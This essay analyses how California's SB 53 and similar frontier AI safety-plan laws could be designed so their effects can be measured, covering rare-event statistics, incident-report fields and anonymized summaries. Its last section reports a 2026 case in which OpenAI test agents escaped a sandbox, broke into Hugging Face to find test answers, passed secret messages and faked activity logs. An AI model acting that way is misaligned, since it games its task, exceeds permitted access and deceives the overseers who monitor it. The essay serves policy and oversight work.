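# Designing frontier AI safety plan laws so that their effects can be evaluated

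## Why a safety plan law is hard to evaluate when no catastrophe occurs

A safety plan law requires a company to write, publish and follow its own plan for managing risk, without prescribing the plan's content in detail. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is a safety plan law for artificial intelligence (AI). It was adopted in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois now have similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data) using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must each publish a plan, called a frontier AI framework, that describes,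 among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what protections it then applies, and how it guards the model against theft. The plan must address catastrophic risk, broadly the risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. For example, a model might give expert help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

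Legislators had both practical and political reasons to let companies write their own plans. In 2024 they passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which required safety testing and yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended drawing on the industry's expertise while checking its claims independently, under the motto "trust but verify". SB 53 followed from that advice, and the legislature's own analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), describes a "very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for the plans. Anthropic, which the law covers, endorsed it partly because of this flexibility. Another argument for flexibility is that little is known about which rules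 would work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench the wrong measures, while late ones may leave society exposed. SB 53 was supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, so it seems fair to ask whether it can at least produce evidence about its own effects.

### What there is to evaluate

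A law is evaluable if its design lets later observers judge from recorded data whether it changed conduct or risk. A law can be effective without being evaluable, because it could prevent a disaster and leave no evidence of having done so. If a useless law is evaluable, legislators can at least learn that they should repeal it.

On November 18, 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, California's government recommended that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards. The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. These incidents may mean that company-written plans don't work, that models became more capable, that companies ran many more tests, or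 that people began to report incidents they used to keep quiet. It's also possible that the plans prevented something worse. A count of incidents can't distinguish between these explanations. The recommendation may still be right, since governments often have to act under uncertainty, but the state could not have based it on a measured effect of SB 53.

The question "did the law work?" also runs together four things that a law might change: documents, company practice, incidents and catastrophic risk.

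Documents are the easiest to check because they are public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This is some evidence that the laws affected what companies publish, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from California and how much from Europe. The institute also judged that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides.

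Company practice means what people inside the company do, including whether they run the tests that the framework describes and hold back a model that fails. There is much less evidence about this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 binds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, similarly objects that the developers themselves write most of what the public gets to read. Both sources favor stronger laws, but a researcher who wanted to show that SB 53 had succeeded would have the same problem verifying compliance.

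Incidents are events such as the theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) or an AI agent breaking into someone else's server. They are closer to what legislators care about, but a count of them depends both on how often they happen and on how often someone notices and reports them. A good reporting law may well therefore raise the count in its first years.

Catastrophic risk is a probability, and nobody can observe a probability directly. It can fall by half, or double, without any visible event.

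A company's safety framework, its testing, its number of incidents and its risk of causing a catastrophe can each change without the others changing. A company can rewrite its framework and test exactly as before. It can test more and still have the same number of incidents because its models have become harder to control. It can also have fewer small incidents while the chance of a very large one stays the same, if the two have different causes. When someone says a safety plan law is working, it helps to ask which of the four they mean, because the evidence is usually about documents, even though the law is usually meant to prevent catastrophes.

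### The arithmetic of rare events

A few years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about whether a safety plan law prevents catastrophes, because they were already rare before the law took effect.

Surgeons faced the same problem in the early 1990s, when many of them reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that if an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

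To apply the rule to AI, let the unit be one developer-year, meaning one developer operating for one year, and let p be the chance of a catastrophe in a developer-year. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in n developer-years is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

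p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

Seven developers over five years make 35 developer-years, so the bound is 3/35, or about 8.6% a year. (Solving the equation exactly gives 8.2%. A stricter convention, which the University of York teaches, uses 2.5% instead of 5% and gives 10%.) Five years without a catastrophe therefore can't quite rule out a yearly rate of 8.6% per developer, which would mean a catastrophe somewhere in the industry roughly every 20 months.

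The figure of seven developers is a guess. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, counts only two, xAI and OpenAI, based on which models the research group Epoch AI estimates used more than 10^26 operations. Two developers over five years give ten developer-years, which is too few for the 3/n shortcut, and the exact calculation can't rule out rates up to about 26%.

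The same formula shows how weakly a clean record discriminates between a safe industry and a dangerous one.

| True yearly rate per developer | Chance of no catastrophe in 35 developer-years |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 84% |
| 1% | 70% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 17% |

Suppose that an observer thinks a law is equally likely to leave the catastrophe rate at 1% or to halve it to 0.5%. After five years with seven developers and no catastrophe, the observer should be about 54% confident that the law halved the rate. Exactly one catastrophe in the same period would also leave the question unsettled, because the observer should then be only about 63% confident that the rate stayed at 1%.

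How much data would be enough? Imagine two groups of developers, one under the law with a yearly rate of 0.5% and one outside it with a rate of 1%. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference that isn't there (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding a difference that is (the power). The standard formula for the size of each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

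where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to those two choices. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005:

n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.000025 ≈ 4,700 developer-years per group

Seven developers would take about 670 years to fill one of the groups. By then the study would have recorded about 47 catastrophes among the developers outside the law and 23 among those under it. Halving the risk is a large effect, and detecting a smaller one would require an even larger study.

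Both calculations also overstate what the data can show. O’Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains that the 3/n rule requires independent events and a constant probability. Frontier developers use similar methods and may share the same blind spots, so their outcomes are not independent. The probability also changes as the models change, so five safe years with weaker models do not establish that stronger ones are safe.

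### No clean comparison

Rarity would matter less if evaluators could compare companies under the law with similar companies outside it, but almost no such companies exist. SB 53 took effect for all large frontier developers on the same day, and the few companies that can afford to train frontier models are the ones governments most want to regulate. Developers just below California's threshold are a poor comparison group because the European Union's AI Act already places its heaviest duties on models trained with 10^25 operations or more. As of May 2026, CSIS counted around fifteen models that fall below California's threshold but are still covered by these EU rules. Companies that train smaller models also have different risks to begin with, so a difference in their records might have nothing to do with the law.

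Comparing the same companies before and after the law isn't much more informative. Nobody had to report incidents to California in 2024, so there is no official count to compare with later ones. Documents do go back further, but comparing them is difficult because the companies already had plans before the law. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organization METR, dates the first voluntary plans to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such plans. Four more joined them later, and twelve had published plans by the time of the survey. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise found in the *International AI Safety Report* that twelve companies published or updated frameworks during 2025, when most such commitments were still voluntary. SB 53 itself contains a finding that major developers had made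 frameworks an industry best practice, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

If companies already have voluntary safety plans, it is hard to tell what a law added. It may have added nothing, because the companies would have done the same anyway. But voluntary plans can lapse, and a law that stops companies from abandoning them under competitive pressure might be very valuable even though the data would show no change. Past behavior isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because the difference depends on what companies would have done in 2027 without the law. Companies may also respond before the law takes effect. If a company improves its framework six months before the deadline because of the law, a simple before-and-after study would count that improvement as part of the baseline.

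Rapid advances in AI also make a law's effects hard to isolate. Bengio and colleagues reported that within a year, AI agents went from reliably doing some coding tasks that take a human under ten minutes to doing some that take half an hour. Ziosi and co-authors recount that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. If incidents double while models become far more capable and far more widely used, the law may have failed, or it may have kept incidents from quadrupling.

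### What an evaluator could use instead

Other fields with rare disasters have had to work around these obstacles, and four of their concepts carry over to AI.

A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. Examples include two airliners passing within a hundred meters of each other, or an AI model breaking out of a test environment and reaching an outside system before an engineer shuts it down. Near misses are useful for evaluation mainly because they are more common than catastrophes, so a study needs less data to detect a law's effect. If each developer had ten near misses a year and a law cut that to five, the equivalent formula for counts gives a required sample of only about five developer-years per group, compared with 4,700 for catastrophes. This calculation relies on the strong assumptions that the events are independent and that companies report equally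 well in both groups.

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred. A taxi company with twenty crashes is dangerous if its cars drove 100,000 miles but very safe if they drove 100 million. For AI, exposure might be measured in hours of agent operation.

A comparison group is a set of companies, models or periods not subject to a rule. Evaluators use it to estimate what would have happened without the rule. If a country installs speed cameras in half of its towns this year and in the other half next year, the towns still waiting are the comparison group.

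A surrogate outcome is something researchers measure when the outcome they care about is too rare or too slow to observe. For example, doctors testing a drug to prevent strokes may measure blood pressure, which responds within weeks. A surrogate is useful only if improving it also improves the real outcome, and whether this holds for AI measurements is an open question.

Legislators can't make catastrophes frequent enough to count, but they can decide what companies must record, who may see the records, and when a rule starts to apply to whom. Clauses of the following kinds bear on different parts of the problem:

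- Incident and near-miss reporting: how often do dangerous events occur and, if companies also report exposure, is the rate per hour of use going up or down?
- Anonymized summaries, in which a government publishes combined incident information without naming companies: can people outside the government follow the trend?
- Staggered or randomized application: did the rule cause a change, or would the change have come anyway?
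- Outside access to company data: do companies do what their plans describe, and do the measurements that they publish hold up?
- Scheduled review: which public body has to look at the evidence, by what date, and does it have to recommend anything?

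## What California's SB 53 records and what it leaves out

SB 53 already contains versions of some of these clauses. Developers must report incidents, a state agency must summarize the reports each year without naming companies, and the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change who the law covers. But the law has no staggered start, and it gives outside researchers no access to company data. Most of the nonpublic information goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

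Under SB 53, companies and their employees supply information through five channels, and state agencies use it to write two yearly reports. The last column of the table uses the four levels of effect from the previous section: documents, company practice, incidents and catastrophic risk.

| Channel | Who supplies the data | Who sees it | What it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers, who review it yearly | The public, with redactions | Documents |
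| Transparency report at a model's release | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | The public, with redactions | Documents, and practice as the company describes it |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers, every three months by default | Cal OES staff who need to know | Practice, and the company's own view of catastrophic risk |
| Critical safety incident report | Frontier developers; members of the public may also file | Cal OES, which may pass it to other officials | Incidents |
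| Whistleblower report | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | The Attorney General, federal authorities or company managers | Practice |
| Yearly incident summary | Cal OES | The Legislature and the Governor | Incidents |
| Yearly whistleblower summary | The Attorney General | The Legislature and the Governor | Practice |

### The channels one by one

A framework must cover ten topics, including how the company uses outside testers and how it would respond to an incident. A minor rule about revisions may be the most useful one for an evaluator. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so each plan should acquire a dated history. If a company loosened a threshold a month before releasing a model that would have crossed it, outsiders could find out. Comparing companies is harder because each one chooses its own format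 and terms. Each may also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. This five-year requirement is the only record-keeping rule in SB 53, and it doesn't cover raw test results or the logs of AI agents.

Transparency reports come closer to company practice because each one covers a particular model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and whatever else it did to follow its framework. A reader can then compare what the company planned with what it says it did. The company writes both the framework and the report, though SB 53 forbids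 materially false statements about either unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

A company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because that duty begins when it makes the model available to someone else. Internal use can still be dangerous, since developers often run their newest models for months on their own code and computers, and a model could escape control there before any customer has access to it. The confidential summaries to Cal OES are supposed to cover this period. They are due every three months by default, but a company can set another "reasonable" schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing. The company also only has to summarize "any assessment" it has made, and the law sets no minimum number of assessments. If one company reports quarterly on five tests and another reports yearly on one, Cal OES would have trouble combining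 the two into a trend.

Under SB 53, whistleblower reports are the only source of information about company practice other than the company itself. The law's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but they don't have to tell the state how many they receive.

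None of the seven channels measures catastrophic risk. The closest is a summary in which a company reports its own judgment of that risk.

### The four fields of an incident report

A critical safety incident is, roughly, an event in which a frontier model contributes to death or injury, or deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report one to Cal OES. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reporting form must include four things:

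- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

This is enough to alert an official that something has happened, but not enough for evaluation. Suppose a company reports one case in 2027 of an internal model disabling its monitoring and lying to engineers about it, then two such cases in 2028. An official couldn't tell from these reports whether the company's safety had become worse.

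The meaning of a change in a company's incident count depends partly on how many hours its agents ran. Suppose a company reported one incident in 2027 and two in 2028, while its agents ran for one million hours in the first year and ten million in the second. The rate fell from 1 to 0.2 incidents per million hours, a drop of 80%. The reporting form doesn't ask for hours of operation, so Cal OES would see only that the count had doubled.

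The form also has no severity scale. One of the 2028 cases might have lasted four minutes on an isolated computer while the other reached the company's model weights, but each would count as one incident. An official could try to grade them from the written descriptions, but a short statement may lack the necessary details, and two officials could easily grade the same statement differently.

Time to detection is a good measure of whether monitoring works, since a company that used to notice problems after two months and now notices them in a day has probably improved. The form has a field for when the incident happened but not for when the company discovered it. Cal OES can estimate the discovery date from the filing date if the company met its 15-day reporting deadline. For example, if an incident occurred on March 1 and the report arrived on April 20, 50 days later, the company discovered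 it between 35 and 50 days after it happened. That would be precise enough to show a change from two months to one day.

The lack of a field for causes may be the most serious gap, because the cause connects an incident to the safety plan. If the model evaded a safeguard described in the plan, that suggests the plan was inadequate. If the company failed to apply the safeguard, that suggests it didn't follow the plan. If the plan never considered the problem, the law may have failed to make the company think broadly enough. The 15-day deadline would probably make a cause field hard to fill in at first, since investigations often take longer than that. SB 53 allows a developer to amend a report when it learns more but doesn't require it to. The law also doesn't require anyone to tell Cal OES whether the company fixed the problem.

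*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends changes that would fill several of these gaps. Companies would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix each failure, and submit to checks that they had made the fixes. The brief also recommends independent investigations of the most serious events, which would explain the causes more credibly than a company's own account.

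Cal OES could probably improve the form by adding questions, without the Legislature amending the law, because the four fields read as a minimum. It is less clear whether developers would have to answer the added questions, since the only regulations that SB 53 expressly allows Cal OES to adopt concern federal reporting rules.

### Who may read the reports

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which people can normally request documents from state agencies. The Legislature's stated reason is that disclosing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Withholding a report seems reasonable while the vulnerability it describes is unpatched, but the exemption has no end date, so it still covers the report ten years after the company has fixed the problem.

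Legislators may also see little of the information the state collects. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they don't have to, and they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. This permission doesn't cover the internal-use summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to personnel with a specific need to know. The yearly incident report doesn't cover those summaries either, so even an aggregate version of them may never leave the agency.

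Some incident reports may never reach Cal OES. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document has reporting standards at least as strict as California's, Cal OES may designate it as a substitute. A developer can then comply by following the federal rules, even if they don't require anything to be sent to California. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force asked a Pentagon official in October to design a process for AI companies to report incidents to federal officials. If Cal OES designated that process and most developers switched to it, California's count of incidents could fall to nearly zero even if nothing about the companies had changed. Cal OES could avoid this by designating only federal rules that ensure the state receives a copy of each report.

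### A worked example of the anonymized summary

Most people will see what Cal OES receives only through its yearly incident summary. The summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the agency has reviewed since the previous one. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or whose disclosure another law prohibits. Cal OES doesn't have to explain what it omits, although developers have to explain their redactions. Because the summary covers incidents by date of review, a backlog could push incidents into the next year's figures.

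Suppose that seven companies are covered and that Cal OES reviews nine incidents in a year. All the numbers here are invented.

| Company | Incidents | Model deceived its developer | Loss of control causing injury | From internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E, F and G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

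Cal OES has the whole table and publishes only the bottom row. Company A knows that it filed four reports, so it can subtract:

rivals' total = published total − own reports = 9 − 4 = 5

A can do the same for every column, and so learns that two of its rivals' five incidents came from internal use. With six rivals, A can't tell which of them had the incidents. If the summary also shows that four companies filed reports, A knows that the five incidents came from three rivals. If only two companies had filed, A would know one rival's exact number, though not the rival's name. If the law covered only two companies, as CSIS estimated, each would learn the other's exact figures from any total that Cal OES published.

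People outside the industry could also match the single incident in that column to Company C, because a loss of control that injures someone will probably be in the news. They would already know about the injury, but they would learn that the state had accepted the incident as a loss of control, which C might be disputing in court.

Statistical agencies have the same problem when a few firms dominate an industry. They commonly publish a number only if at least three firms contributed to it. Under that rule, Cal OES could publish the eight deception incidents, which came from A, B and D, but would have to withhold the one loss-of-control incident. If the summary also gave the total of nine, readers could subtract eight and recover the withheld number, so Cal OES would have to withhold either the total or the deception count as well. If it withheld the total, it also couldn't publish that five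 incidents came from internal use and four did not, because those add up to nine. A cautious official may report only that there were "fewer than ten incidents, most of them involving deception".

That sentence would protect Company C, but it would be nearly useless for evaluation. If the next year's summary repeated it, readers could not tell whether the count had fallen from nine to two or risen from two to nine.

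Exact totals would be better but still noisy. Suppose the count drops from nine one year to five the next. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, each of the fourteen incidents would have been equally likely to occur in either year, and a split at least as uneven as nine to five would happen about 42% of the time. A year with no incidents would also be weak evidence, as are a few years without a catastrophe.

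Still, Cal OES could publish quite a lot without exposing anyone, at least with seven companies:

- the number of companies that have a duty to report, and the exact number of incidents, including zero
- how many reports it received from developers and from the public, and how many it decided did not qualify
- the median number of days between an incident and the report
- the combined hours of agent operation across all companies, rounded
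- the share of incidents for which the company has finished a fix
- types and causes of incident, pooled over three years and shown only where at least three companies contributed
- how many companies sent their internal-use summaries on time.

Cal OES would have to start collecting data on the hours and the fixes, but it should already have the data for most of the other items. It would still have to choose between publishing the exact total and a full breakdown by type, because the two together can sometimes expose a company. I would prioritize the total because an evaluator needs it to calculate a rate. The last item would be especially informative about compliance. Cal OES could report that seven out of seven companies complied without revealing any secrets. If only six did, the figure would not name the company that failed, although the other six could reveal it by announcing that they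 had complied.

### What legislators removed

An earlier version of SB 53 would have produced more evidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analyzed the bill on July 16, 2025, and proposed amendments to strengthen it. Legislators had narrowed the bill considerably by the time the committee considered it again on September 11.

| Subject | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | Law as enacted |
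|---|---|---|
| Audits | Yearly outside audits of compliance, from 2030 | None |
| Internal-use risk assessments | Published | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Model deceiving its developer outside a test | Always reportable | Reportable if it materially increases catastrophic risk |
| Outside testers | Company states their access, their independence and any limits on them | Company states the extent of their involvement |
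| Repeatability of tests | Company describes how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments | No such duty |
| Yearly incident summary | Attorney General publishes it | Cal OES sends it to the Legislature and Governor |

The audits were probably the largest loss for evaluation. Each one would have assessed whether a company followed its own safety protocol, and none of the surviving channels provides an independent check of that. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, by Bommasani and colleagues, had recommended that policy use third-party assessments, and the committee added the audits a month after its publication to carry out that recommendation. The 2030 date was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow, so even under the stronger bill, the first audit results would have arrived four years after the law took effect. Illinois has since put an audit requirement in its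 own law.

The definition of an incident changed before SB 53 was enacted. As a result, companies don't have to report a theft of model weights that hurts nobody, even though it is a near miss.

The two lines about testing have received less attention, but I think they matter. If a company says outsiders tested its model, it makes a big difference whether they had six weeks with full access or three days with a restricted version, and whether the company could stop them from publishing. The July bill would have made those facts public for each model.

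The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in September that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. The committee didn't give a separate reason for each change, so it's hard to know which ones were necessary to pass the bill. At the September hearing, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, described the new treatment of internal-use assessments simply as a switch from regular public reports to confidential ones, according to a CalMatters transcript.

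Some changes strengthened the law. Legislators lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and they added the fourth field of the incident report, on internal use. But they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just large enough to face it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

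### Evidence about AI and evidence about the law

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that it was always a first step, meant to produce evidence for later laws. Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's implementation report of November 2026, add that the law empowers government bodies to verify what the companies claim. They think much depends on the state's early decisions, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident information. (Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has since joined Cal OES.) *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, makes a similar argument for a different reason, which is that disclosure and incident reports let legislators base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones.

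I find this persuasive as a defense of passing a modest law under uncertainty, but evidence about AI is different from evidence about SB 53. Legislators might learn from a transparency report that new models are much better at hacking, which would help them write the next law, but they wouldn't learn whether the current law had made anybody more careful. SB 53 also provides little of the verification in "trust but verify". Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send, and the Attorney General can sue, but the law doesn't give Cal OES the power to inspect a company or demand its records. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions", whereas managing catastrophic risk would require verified compliance. Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this criticism,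 since they write that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

SB 53's first year gave little reason to expect that the law would generate evidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Two Assembly committees held a hearing on August 10. The agenda scheduled two hours and listed speakers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity*, 2026). Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, told legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it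 was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Her complaint is too strong for the public documents, because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it seems right for the rest of the law. An outsider can't tell whether a company ran the tests in its framework or sent its internal-use summaries to Cal OES. If a company has filed no incident reports, even Cal OES can't easily tell whether the company had no incidents or failed to report them. GovAI notes that the public learned of the year's AI breakouts from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that were breached. Cal OES may also hold informative reports that nobody else has seen, but Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that no breakout so far had clearly met the reporting standard in California's law or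 in similar laws in New York and Illinois.

As of early December 2026, there is little official output to assess. Cal OES has opened a confidential portal for reports, described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but it has not yet had to produce a summary of them. That duty begins on January 1, 2027, and the statute doesn't clearly set a deadline for the first summary. The Department of Technology must deliver its recommendations "on or before" that date. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the OpenAI intrusion, but it isn't clear that the investigation relies on SB 53. There appears to be no public record of a penalty under the law.

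Legislators may change the reporting rules before they have seen a full year of results. After another oversight hearing in October, Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that Bauer-Kahan had promised a package of new bills for the next session. In November, the governor recommended that the state expand incident reporting and require independent testing. A broader definition of an incident would probably produce more useful data, but yearly counts would no longer be comparable. If the 2027 summary contains two incidents and the 2028 summary contains forty, readers won't know how much of the increase came from the new definition. Cal OES could solve this with fairly little extra work by classifying one year's reports under both definitions and publishing both totals.

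## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the definition of a reportable incident

California can count only the events that developers have to report, so its count depends on how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. The definition's first serious test was the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### What OpenAI knew and when

In early summer 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It turned off some of the safeguards it uses in public products and ran the models in a test environment designed to keep them off the open internet. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's main account of the event, attributes most of the activity to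 a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

The intrusion lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to a background paper by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Hugging Face detected it within days and made it public on July 16. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system that had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI didn't realize the agents were its own until July 20, a day after a security alert, and announced its role on July 21.

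In late May, an OpenAI team had already noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced it to agents using a message board to move through the company's network, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing. OpenAI says the leaders of that response didn't know about the message board.

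Suppose a law had required OpenAI to report unauthorized activity by its agents even if nobody was harmed. The table shows when each report would have been due under New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline.

| What OpenAI had noticed | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a message board and unapproved internet access | June 3 at the latest | June 15 at the latest |
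| June 27: agents moving through its network | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 5: a security incident after an outage | July 8 | July 20 |
| July 20: the link to Hugging Face | July 23 | August 4 |

The state would have received three reports before the intrusion began on July 9 if the deadline were 72 hours, but might have received only one if it were 15 days. Under the longer deadline, the report on the June 27 alert would have been due on the fourth day of the intrusion.

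The reports might not have prevented anything, since OpenAI's staff saw the June alert and let the test continue, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to stop a test. But an evaluator would learn much more from three near misses followed by a serious incident than from the serious incident alone, because the evaluator could see how long the company took to recognize the problem.

### Why the intrusion was not clearly reportable

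SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. In the text reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive of AI laws, they are roughly:

- weight theft: unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
- catastrophe: harm that occurs because a catastrophic risk has materialized
- loss of control: a developer's loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
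- deception: a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behavior and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The weight theft, catastrophe and loss-of-control categories all require actual harm. Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, divide that category into three conditions and find each at least somewhat uncertain.

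One condition is that the model deceived its developer. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents may have used every available means to solve their task, without trying to hide anything. In late August, outside investigators, whose access OpenAI had limited, published findings that strengthened the case for deception. Mission Local reports that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs.

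Another condition excludes some tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the law as excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. Some of the behavior also began outside any test, since the first message that OpenAI found dates from a training run on May 12.

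The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The intrusion resembled two behaviors in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of harm on a catastrophic scale. Arnold and Llerena consider an intrusion with limited financial harm quite far removed from that.

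An incident is reportable only if all three conditions hold, which makes it easy to justify not reporting. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks each condition is 70% likely to hold. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.7³, or about 34%. The lawyer could advise in good faith that the company has no duty to report.

Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told legislators on August 10 that the event "did not meet the threshold", but the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), doesn't show him explaining which condition it had failed to meet. OpenAI's witness declined to classify the incident until the company had finished its investigation. The Assembly committee had summarized reportable incidents for the hearing as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, which omits the deception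 category. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. Cal OES may have had good reasons for its conclusion, but it doesn't seem to have explained them in public.

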